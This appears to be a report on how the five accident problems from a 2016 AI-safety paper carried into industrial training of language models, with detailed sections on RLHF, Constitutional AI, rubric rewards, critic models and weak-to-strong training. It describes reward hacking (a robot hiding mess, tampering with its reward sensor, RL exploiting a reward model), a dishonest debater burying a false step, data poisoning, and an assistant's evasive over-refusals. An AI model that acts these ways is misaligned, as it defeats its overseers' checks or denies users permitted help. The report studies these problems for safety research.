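# What became of the five "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" of 2016 in industrial practice

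## The 2016 paper and its five problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a research agenda for machine learning, in which programs learn from data or from trial and error. It covers five ways a learning system can cause unintended harm: negative side effects, reward hacking, failures of scalable oversight, unsafe exploration and distributional shift. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, a deep-learning group. John Schulman came from OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt from Stanford and Paul Christiano from Berkeley. Amodei had moved to OpenAI by the end of August 2016, and he and Olah later helped found Anthropic, a company in a position to act on the list.

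### Why "accidents"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design of a real AI system. The designer had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, but the system did damage instead. This can happen when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over how the system learns, or make other implementation errors. An accident requires neither malice nor an especially clever machine.

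*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deliberately left out superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Much of the public debate in 2016 concerned superintelligence, and the usual reference was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. Amodei and colleagues thought that accidents could be discussed without such scenarios, which in their view pulled people into speculation without much precision. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Olah called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems.

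Amodei explained the reasoning at more length two months later, in a Future of Life Institute interview (Conn's *Transcript*, 2016). He had found two bodies of writing. One was technical and scattered, and people working on one kind of failure paid little attention to those working on another. The other came from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he found it thought-provoking but remote from any system he could test. He wanted to work between the two. He described his difference with the long-term camp as tactical, because a researcher with an existing system can test a suspected flaw, find that only part of it is there, and try again. He thought the extreme scenarios Bostrom wrote about were roughly what these same problems become when the system is more powerful than people.

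The paper's framing appealed to people who otherwise agreed on little. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had spoken against long-term fears, publicly praised its authors, and according to Amodei, people who held those fears liked the paper too. But the framing rests on a bet that lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones.

### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues sorted the problems by where in the design process things go wrong and illustrated each with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The central concept is the objective function, the formula that scores the system's behavior and so defines its goal.

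Two of the problems come from getting that formula wrong. One is negative side effects, meaning damage to parts of the world that the objective leaves out. Suppose the robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The designer meant something like "move the box, subject to common sense about everything else", but the formula rewards only moving the box, so the robot will knock the vase over if that is even slightly faster. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything else in the room that the robot might damage.

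In reward hacking, the robot scores well on its objective but defeats the objective's purpose. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can disable its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. If the designer rewards bleach use because it usually accompanies good cleaning, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. In the extreme case, a system could tamper with the sensor or circuit that computes its reward, which researchers call wireheading. Amodei and colleagues argued that these failures are a fit subject for research, even if each one looks like a designer's mistake to fix case by case, because they have common causes, such as goals that a system can observe only in part.

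Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when the designer can recognise a good result but can't check for it often. For the cleaning robot, the true objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. Training takes too many attempts to judge each one that way, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user seems pleased or whether any dirt is visible. It should throw away candy wrappers and put aside a stray phone without asking about every object. In the Conn interview, Amodei gave the example of a concert ticket, which is rubbish only after the concert.

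The last two problems arise even when the objective is right. A system that learns by trial must sometimes take actions whose results it can't predict, and safe exploration means keeping those actions from doing serious harm. The robot may try different mopping strokes, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes this as arguably the most studied of the five, since people who train robot helicopters had long had to worry about crashes.

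Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and the conditions in which it works. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use chemicals that ruin an office, or wash a pet with soap because it has never seen one before. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a system that trains on a distribution $p_0$ and is then used on a different one, $p^*$. The system should often perform well on $p^*$, and it should detect when it is performing badly. The second goal is separate because learning systems are often wrong with great confidence. The paper cites first-hand experience with speech recognisers that trained on clean recordings and then failed on noisy ones without any drop in reported confidence.

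The grouping is a little untidy. The abstract of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes the last group as bad behaviour "during the learning process", which fits the mop but not the pet, since the robot may have finished learning long before it meets one. The body of the paper widens the description to bad decisions caused by too little data, poorly chosen data or too limited a model, which fits better. The groups also overlap. If visible dirt is the only practical signal, the objective ignores the vase and rewards the robot for hiding the mess, so scarce oversight also leads to side effects and reward hacking. Amodei called the robot a parable, which seems the right way to read it.

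### From robots to language models

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is mostly about agents that learn by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries actions and those that earn a higher score become more likely. It also discusses classifiers and speech recognisers. The experiments it proposes use Atari games, simulated rooms and pole-balancing tasks. It mentions a language model briefly, as a system that might produce offensive text with high confidence that the text is fine. It names three trends that would make the problems more pressing: the rise of RL, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. All three came about, though through language models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the company's new model had helped engineers through software migrations, designed three working electronic devices and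 turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a formal one in 30 hours.

A model of this kind goes through several stages of training, and the five problems enter at different ones.

The first is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers feed it an enormous body of writing, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its parameters $\theta$ so that each actual next token becomes more probable given the ones before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the objective as

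$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. There is no vase or mop at this stage, and the model takes no actions in the world. It picks up broad knowledge, but a model that only continues text will not reliably follow an instruction.

Everything after that counts as post-training, which begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model continues to learn to predict text, but now from examples of the behaviour its developers want. The amount of text can still be large. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a model for command-line work, reports two rounds of fine-tuning, the first on more than 240 billion tokens and the second on more than 50 billion.

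The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then use RL to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, says the penalty prevents reward hacking but somewhat limits exploration. "Prevents" is too strong, but a single setting in a standard training recipe now affects two of the 2016 problems.

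RL on tasks with automatic graders works the same way, but replaces the reward model with a grader that can check the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one such stage, which covered terminal use, office work, software engineering, search, mathematics, safety and other areas. The model made 16 attempts at each sampled task. The algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so that better-than-average attempts become more likely. The design in *IQuest-Q1* adds penalties for reward hacking and for breaking a user's constraints. It also sorts failures by cause before the model learns from them. The model's own errors count, faults in the surrounding software don't, and samples affected by a grader fault are held back.

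This stage looks most like the world of the 2016 paper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that when a model only writes an answer, its next "state" is just the text so far plus one more token. Once the model runs commands in a terminal or clicks through a website, it gets back results it did not write, and it can delete a file just as the robot could break a vase. Effort has also shifted toward this stage. Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

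Before release, the lab tests the finished model and publishes the results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, for two versions of Claude, covers seven areas, including dangerous capabilities, agent safety, and alignment, which is roughly whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for some. Monitoring continues after release. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring, so that one failure does less damage.

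### What counts as "routine"

In this report, a practice is routine if a lab's own documents describe it as a regular step in training, testing or deploying its frontier models (the most capable general models of the day). It is academic if researchers study it in published work but no document shows its use in such a model. Some practices fall in between, such as a method that a lab tried once and reported as an experiment.

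System cards are good evidence of testing. The September card has a section on reward hacking and lying in RL environments. A new card followed ten weeks later. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of it by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, uses the same numbered headings for training, dangerous capabilities, cyber, safeguards and agents, and labels the first "the usual". This repetition suggests that the tests are a routine step.

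They are much poorer evidence for training methods. The September card runs to more than 200 pages, but only about one describes training. It says that Anthropic pre-trained the model, then post-trained and fine-tuned it, and that crowd workers help through "preference selection". DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists training data and methods as undisclosed for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Companies that publish their models' weights tend to explain more, which is why the details above come from Nvidia and IQuest, but their practices may not match those of the leading labs. So a finding of "academic" means only that no public document shows the method in use, and tests will tend to look more routine than training methods do.

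Each problem is also distinct from the remedies proposed for it. For side effects, Amodei and colleagues suggested, among other things, penalising an agent for changing its environment. A lab could work hard on side effects without ever computing such a penalty, or adopt a proposed method for reasons unrelated to accidents. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" itself describes its ideas on side effects and reward hacking as preliminary. A 2018 post on the blog foldl.me raised a related concern about safety research in general, that solutions for one kind of system may not carry over if the underlying technology changes. The technology did change, from agents that start with no knowledge of the world to models trained on a large part of the internet. A remedy for the first kind may be useless for the second, even though the problem remains.

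Did the problems that most directly affected product quality become routine work in industry, while the others stayed academic? Product quality here means how well a model does what its paying users want. It excludes harm to other people and risks that users cannot yet see.

### Two later verdicts on the list

Schulman and Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, helped to revise its list in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), written with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. The newer paper has four headings: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (spotting them), alignment (steering the system) and systemic safety (making the system's surroundings safer). These headings sort problems by line of defence, whereas the 2016 list sorts them by what the designer got wrong.

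Distributional shift fared best, with two headings: one for robustness to rare and extreme events, and one for detecting unfamiliar inputs and producing well-calibrated confidence estimates. Reward hacking became "proxy gaming" under alignment, and side effects became "unintended consequences", with a call for agents that prefer reversible actions. Scalable oversight and safe exploration lost their headings. Scalable oversight partly survives in a suggestion that future systems help to verify statements that people can't check in reasonable time, and safe exploration in a call for agents that keep to constraints and act cautiously.

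Large pre-trained models, which had become hard to ignore after GPT-3, prompted much of the new material. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that such models acquire abilities their makers discover only later, and that an attacker could plant hidden behaviour in them through training data scraped from the web. Neither problem clearly fits the 2016 list. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubted that commercial incentives would be enough to ensure safety. They cited the 737 MAX, which Boeing designed in a hurry to keep up with competitors and whose two crashes killed 346 people.

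Raji and Dobbe (2024) raised a more basic objection in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They matched three of the five problems with real failures and found that the 2016 paper's vocabulary mostly did not capture what had happened, because the paper concentrates on the developer's control over a technical system, while the official causes of real accidents often lie with people and organisations.

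Their best evidence concerns cars, which they file under safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. As a safeguard, managers could review how operators behaved, but US investigators found that they rarely did, and blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car but did not, and the investigators named overreliance on automation as a key cause.

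The other two cases match their problems less closely. For side effects, Raji and Dobbe used the lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, a film-recommendation contest that exposed private viewing records. They also included the underpaid workers who label data and the energy used in training. For scalable oversight, they used IBM Watson's cancer adviser, on which a Houston hospital had spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so Watson's advice drew on guidelines and journal articles instead. The project closed without any physician trusting it with actual patients.

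Some of these objections to the 2016 paper can be answered. The Uber car was not exploring in the paper's sense, since it was not trying uncertain actions in order to learn from them. Netflix's exposure of the records was a human decision, and Amodei and colleagues had listed privacy, along with fairness, security and misuse, among related subjects that they supported but left to others. They also did not claim that technical methods would be enough. Their definition of an accident includes implementation errors, and they wrote that methods against side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought by designers about each system. The Watson case, in which an easily obtained substitute replaced the information that mattered, fits scalable oversight rather well. Others have found the categories usable. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, calls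 the paper a landmark and discusses its five problems with examples of failures and preventive measures.

None of that addresses the point about Uber's managers. When Amodei and colleagues discussed human oversight of risky actions, they worried that there would be too many actions to check, or that the actions would happen too fast for a person to judge. They did not consider an overseer who has the records and doesn't open them. Hendrycks and colleagues came closer when they looked at how the crews of nuclear plants and aircraft carriers avoid disasters, but they mostly proposed better detectors for such crews. The gap also affects the test for "routine", because a system card can show that a lab runs a check on every model without showing that anyone would hold back a release over the result.

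## Scalable oversight: learning a reward from limited human judgement

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" framed scalable oversight as a problem researchers could study experimentally, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a score for everything it does. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the score for only a small fraction of its attempts, or episodes, but is still evaluated on all of them. The agent could learn from the scored episodes alone, but it would learn very slowly. The challenge is to use the unscored episodes so that it learns almost as fast as if every episode were scored.

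For that, the agent needs a proxy, something easy to measure that predicts the true score. It may be able to find one itself. The cleaning robot might learn that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection well, and later that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort and predicts it nearly as well. Occasional detailed inspections guard against cheating, because visible dirt stops predicting the inspector's verdict once the robot sweeps a mess under the rug.

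"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested several ways to learn a reward from limited human judgement. In "supervised reward learning", developers train a model to predict the score and use its predictions wherever the real score is missing. In an active version, the agent also chooses which episodes to ask about. The paper also suggested that people could supply rough rules or statistics covering many decisions at once, or that a top-level agent could split a job into parts and reward sub-agents for finishing them. In the first proposed experiment, an agent would learn to balance a pole while seeing the score on a random 10% of episodes. Later experiments would use Atari games and then perhaps a walking robot scored by a person. The paper added that a good method would probably be useful for reinforcement learning regardless of safety.

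Supervised reward learning is the suggestion that spread. It became RLHF, and four of the paper's six authors worked on that line of research.

### How RLHF works

Researchers had already trained agents on human ratings in much simpler settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to large neural networks playing games and controlling simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to text. Amodei and Christiano co-authored both papers.

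Both teams asked for comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent scores on a numerical scale.

In the version for text, the reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number $r$. No one tells it what that number should be. Training assumes only that the gap between two answers' scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952:

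$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. When a person has chosen A, the reward model's loss on that comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

and training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss over all comparisons as small as possible.

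Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(1), or about 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. The model gave B a chance of only 0.27, so if the person chooses B, the loss is about 1.31 and training narrows the gap much more strongly. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same results, because the loss depends only on the gap.

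In the RL stage, the reward model scores answers in place of people, so one person's choice can influence the scores of many answers that no one will read.

The danger is that the reward model has learned only from the kind of text the language model wrote at the start. As RL changes the language model, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data, and RL will find whatever it happens to overrate (a form of reward hacking). Ziegler and colleagues described this as distributional shift, so two more of the five problems turn up inside the remedy for a third. Their defence was the penalty for drifting too far, which they took from earlier work on dialogue and machine-composed music. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the language model earns

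$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ gives the answer's probability under the model in training, $\rho$ gives its probability under the model as it was at the start, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the new model is 20 times as likely as the old one to write some answer, the penalty is about 0.3, so a score of 1.2 counts as 0.9.

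Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, while asking raters to judge only its style.

### A backflip in under an hour

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to decide which showed better behaviour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 such judgements nearly matched agents trained on the real score. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 judgements each. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a standard agent trained on the real score, because the raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car.

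The more interesting results came from tasks that had no score, such as doing a good backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, far below the 10% in the 2016 proposal. The researchers estimated that learning a reward cut the human interaction needed by a factor of about 1,000. For an Atari game, five hours of labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and computing cost roughly $25, so there was little to gain from asking people even fewer questions.

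In the active version, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent people the pairs of clips on which those models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The timing of the comparisons mattered more than how they were selected. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the agent in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

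The judgements in these experiments were quicker to make than those in the original problem, though. The cleaning robot's true objective was a user's opinion after a few hours of looking around, while people in the experiments judged two-second clips. RLHF reduces the number of judgements people have to make but doesn't improve the quality of each one. Later methods, such as debate between models and weak-to-strong training, deal with work that people can't judge well.

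### From robots to a product

The gap showed up as soon as researchers applied the method to text. Ziegler and colleagues began with the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. 5,000 human choices were enough to train it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and in the descriptive task people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising took 60,000 choices, and the trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some raters seem to have used it as a quick sign of accuracy, so they may have rewarded copying because it was easy to check.

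GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, had learned only to continue text, but customers wanted it to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to teach it this with the help of about 40 contractors, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. To train the reward model, they ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the contractor has to read the prompt only once. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

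Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final fine-tuning and RL runs for the largest model together took less than 2% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending on this kind of training was more cost-effective than spending on larger models.

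They also reported that RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tests. They called this an alignment tax and warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax. Mixing some ordinary pre-training into the RL stage removed most of the loss.

The method began as safety research, but the training choices favoured the product. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with avoiding harm, and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The resulting model mostly followed harmful instructions, and when told to produce toxic text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The reward also did not reflect a single human standard. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money, the team usually had only one person label each comparison.

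The commercial value of RLHF is disputed. In the comments on an online post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant quoted and disagreed with the view that RLHF mattered little to revenue because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. The participant credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. The InstructGPT figures support the participant's objection, at least on quality, since raters preferred the RLHF model 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained only on the contractors' examples.

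A commenter in the same discussion doubted that the safety researchers were needed, arguing that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT and that Schulman would have arrived at RLHF, or something equally good, anyway. Schulman is an awkward example because he helped write the 2016 paper. He and Christiano both co-authored the InstructGPT paper, which used PPO, an RL algorithm from an earlier paper led by Schulman. According to Filan (2021), Christiano had gone on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team. It is hard to say what companies would have done without a safety agenda, because the same people worked on both safety and the companies' models.

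### Replacing the raters with a model

By 2022, RLHF typically needed tens of thousands of human labels, and a change of policy could mean collecting them again. At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, including Amodei and Olah, tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). They instead wrote 16 principles in plain English, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

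Training had two phases. In the first, a model that already followed instructions received a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, criticised its answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. A pre-trained model then learned from the rewritten answers by supervised fine-tuning.

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose the one that better fitted a principle, in a multiple-choice format. The probabilities it gave to options A and B served as the label, so a label could be 70% A instead of simply A. Bai and colleagues found that these soft labels worked much better. From there the process was the same as RLHF. The reward model learned from 182,831 comparisons about harm, all made by a model, and 135,296 about helpfulness, all made by people.

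The main benefit to the product was a less evasive assistant. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels of harm, often gave stock refusals because crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. The new assistant usually engaged with such prompts and explained its objections. In tests, crowd workers also judged it less harmful than similarly helpful assistants trained on human labels.

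That comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels, because the workers who ran the final tests had instructions to prefer answers that weren't evasive, and the labels dated from before those instructions existed. Correcting this would have meant paying for a new set of labels, whereas the researchers could change a constitution by editing a sentence. They did so when training went on too long and the model became preachy, telling people who had asked about something else entirely that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

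People still wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, while a model wrote the other 140,335, and crowd workers still decided which finished assistant was better. The researchers admitted picking the 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way. They also warned that automating supervision could make the decisions behind a model's behaviour harder to see.

### Checklists instead of a single score

The comparisons in Constitutional AI still ended up in a reward model that gives each answer one overall score. Such scores can be unreliable when a task has no single correct answer, according to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), and developers have increasingly turned to rubrics, which are checklists for grading. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria written for one particular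 prompt, covering matters such as factual correctness, tone and presentation. A grader model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the reward is a weighted average of those decisions:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $a_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. For example, a medical question might have three criteria: naming the right drug (weight 5), warning about an interaction (3) and using plain language (2). An answer that names the drug in plain language but omits the warning scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. A developer can see that the answer lost 0.3 for omitting the warning, which a single learned score wouldn't show.

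Much of the research in 2026 also uses models to write these rubrics. The amount of human judgement left varies. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports, and rewards it when a rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. People still supply comparisons, but these now shape the criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a grader without human comparisons. Several frontier models apply the same rubric to the same answer, and the grader learns to match their median verdict on each criterion.

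*Rubricon* (2026) tests how well machine-written rubrics work as a training reward. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, each on rubrics from a different generator, then graded both against the expert-written rubrics of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The copy trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored higher at every checkpoint. This is encouraging, but neither copy was trained on expert rubrics, so the result doesn't show how much quality is lost by doing without experts. The same grader model scored both the training and the final test, so some of the improvement could reflect that grader's biases.

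### What labs do now

In published work, DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, has gone furthest in reducing the need for human labels. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 models, fixed rules or test cases score the tasks that are easy to check, with no learned reward. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which needs many human labels, with a model that grades the work using rubrics. The same model does the tasks and grades them, and RL trains it to do both at once, using what DeepSeek calls "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

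DeepSeek defends this design by arguing that a model that reasons better will also judge better, so its scoring improves along with its answers. The worry is that a model grading its own answers will miss mistakes it doesn't know are mistakes. Constitutional AI ran a similar risk, though human comparisons still made up over 40% of its reward model's data.

Anthropic still uses both a constitution and human judgement. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the aim of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in "Claude's constitution". The card's account of training doesn't specify whether comparisons made by models are still used for this, as they were in 2022. Like the September card, it lists preference selection among the jobs of Anthropic's paid crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. By the definition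 used here, learning from human preferences is therefore routine at Anthropic, nine years after contractors compared clips of simulated robots.

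## Scalable oversight: supervising work that people cannot check

RLHF assumes that the person comparing two answers can tell which is better. Most people can judge a simulated backflip, but few can judge a long proof or a change to a large codebase. When raters can't tell good work from bad, the reward model learns what looks good to them, and RL trains the language model to produce that instead.

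By 2024, people already had trouble checking ordinary code. OpenAI's contract code reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each example. Even so, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models caught many more planted bugs than the reviewers did. A model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

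### Getting help with the judging

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested an early version of one answer, hierarchical RL, in which a top-level agent delegates parts of a job to sub-agents. The top-level agent can learn from rare judgements of the whole job because the sub-agents get frequent feedback on their parts. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues noted that the sub-agents may not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may not serve the person's.

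Two proposals from 2018 use delegation to help people judge work they cannot check on their own. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines the results. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model can help with a harder question, and the cycle repeats.

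Recursive reward modelling, from Jan Leike and colleagues, applies a similar idea to RLHF. Models trained on tasks that people can judge help people judge a harder task, and those assisted judgements train the next reward model. To grade a history book, for example, a person might have one model check the dates and another compare the quotations with their sources. Both methods work only if hard tasks can be split into parts that someone can check and small errors do not build up from one round to the next.

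Christiano and Amodei also proposed debate in 2018, with Geoffrey Irving. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the winning model. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If one debater claims that a program is safe, the other can point to an unsafe line, and the judge has to check only that line. But a dishonest debater might build an argument so long and complicated that nobody can find the false step.

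A trained critic is a simpler version of debate, in which one model looks for faults in another's work and nobody has to reply.

Weak-to-strong training relies on a stronger model to learn the intended task from a weaker supervisor without copying the supervisor's mistakes. It does not improve the supervisor's ability to judge the work.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to pursue both kinds of approach. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, OpenAI proposed using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and studying how models generalise to tasks that people can't supervise. Each of the team's best-known papers covers one half of that plan.

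### Learning to criticise from planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out faults in code. This created a circular problem, because contractors who can't find the bugs can't tell which critique is right.

The solution was to have contractors plant the bugs. A contractor edited model-written code to add a subtle mistake, then described it as if they had caught it in review. They also ran an existing critic on the code three times to check that it missed the bug at least once. The contractor then compared several critiques of the code, already knowing what a good one should mention.

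Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. By a rough extrapolation, a model without CriticGPT's special training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training to match it.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could cause reviewers to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People working with it wrote more thorough reviews than people alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model alone. But code suits this method well because a programmer can usually confirm a bug once someone points it out. A complaint that an essay is shallow may be as hard to judge as the essay itself.

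### A weak teacher and a strong student

Nobody in 2023 had a superhuman model for people to supervise, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the people. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A much larger model then learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

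$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that encouraged the student to make confident predictions even when the supervisor disagreed, which raised the figure to nearly 80%. The method did poorly at predicting which ChatGPT answer people would prefer, the task closest to RLHF.

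Burns and colleagues did not recommend deploying any of their methods. They also warned that the test might be too easy, because GPT-4's pre-training text included examples of people doing similar tasks well. No such examples exist for superhuman work. A future model may also be much better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's errors.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, returned to predicting people's preferences between chat answers, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data.

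The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit as many solutions as they liked to the final test. Wen and colleagues also tried another of the agents' methods at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. That method had reached 0.78 on the small models, but here it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspected they had not drawn out the larger model's preferences properly.

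A weak supervisor may do better by giving advice than by giving answers or verdicts. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) had weak models write critiques for stronger ones, then trained the stronger models to behave as they did when given the best critiques. This improved results on tests of instruction-following and graduate-level science, even where the weak model's own labels were unreliable. The weak model only has to suggest a useful correction, which is easier than solving the problem or giving a final verdict.

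### Debate before a weaker judge

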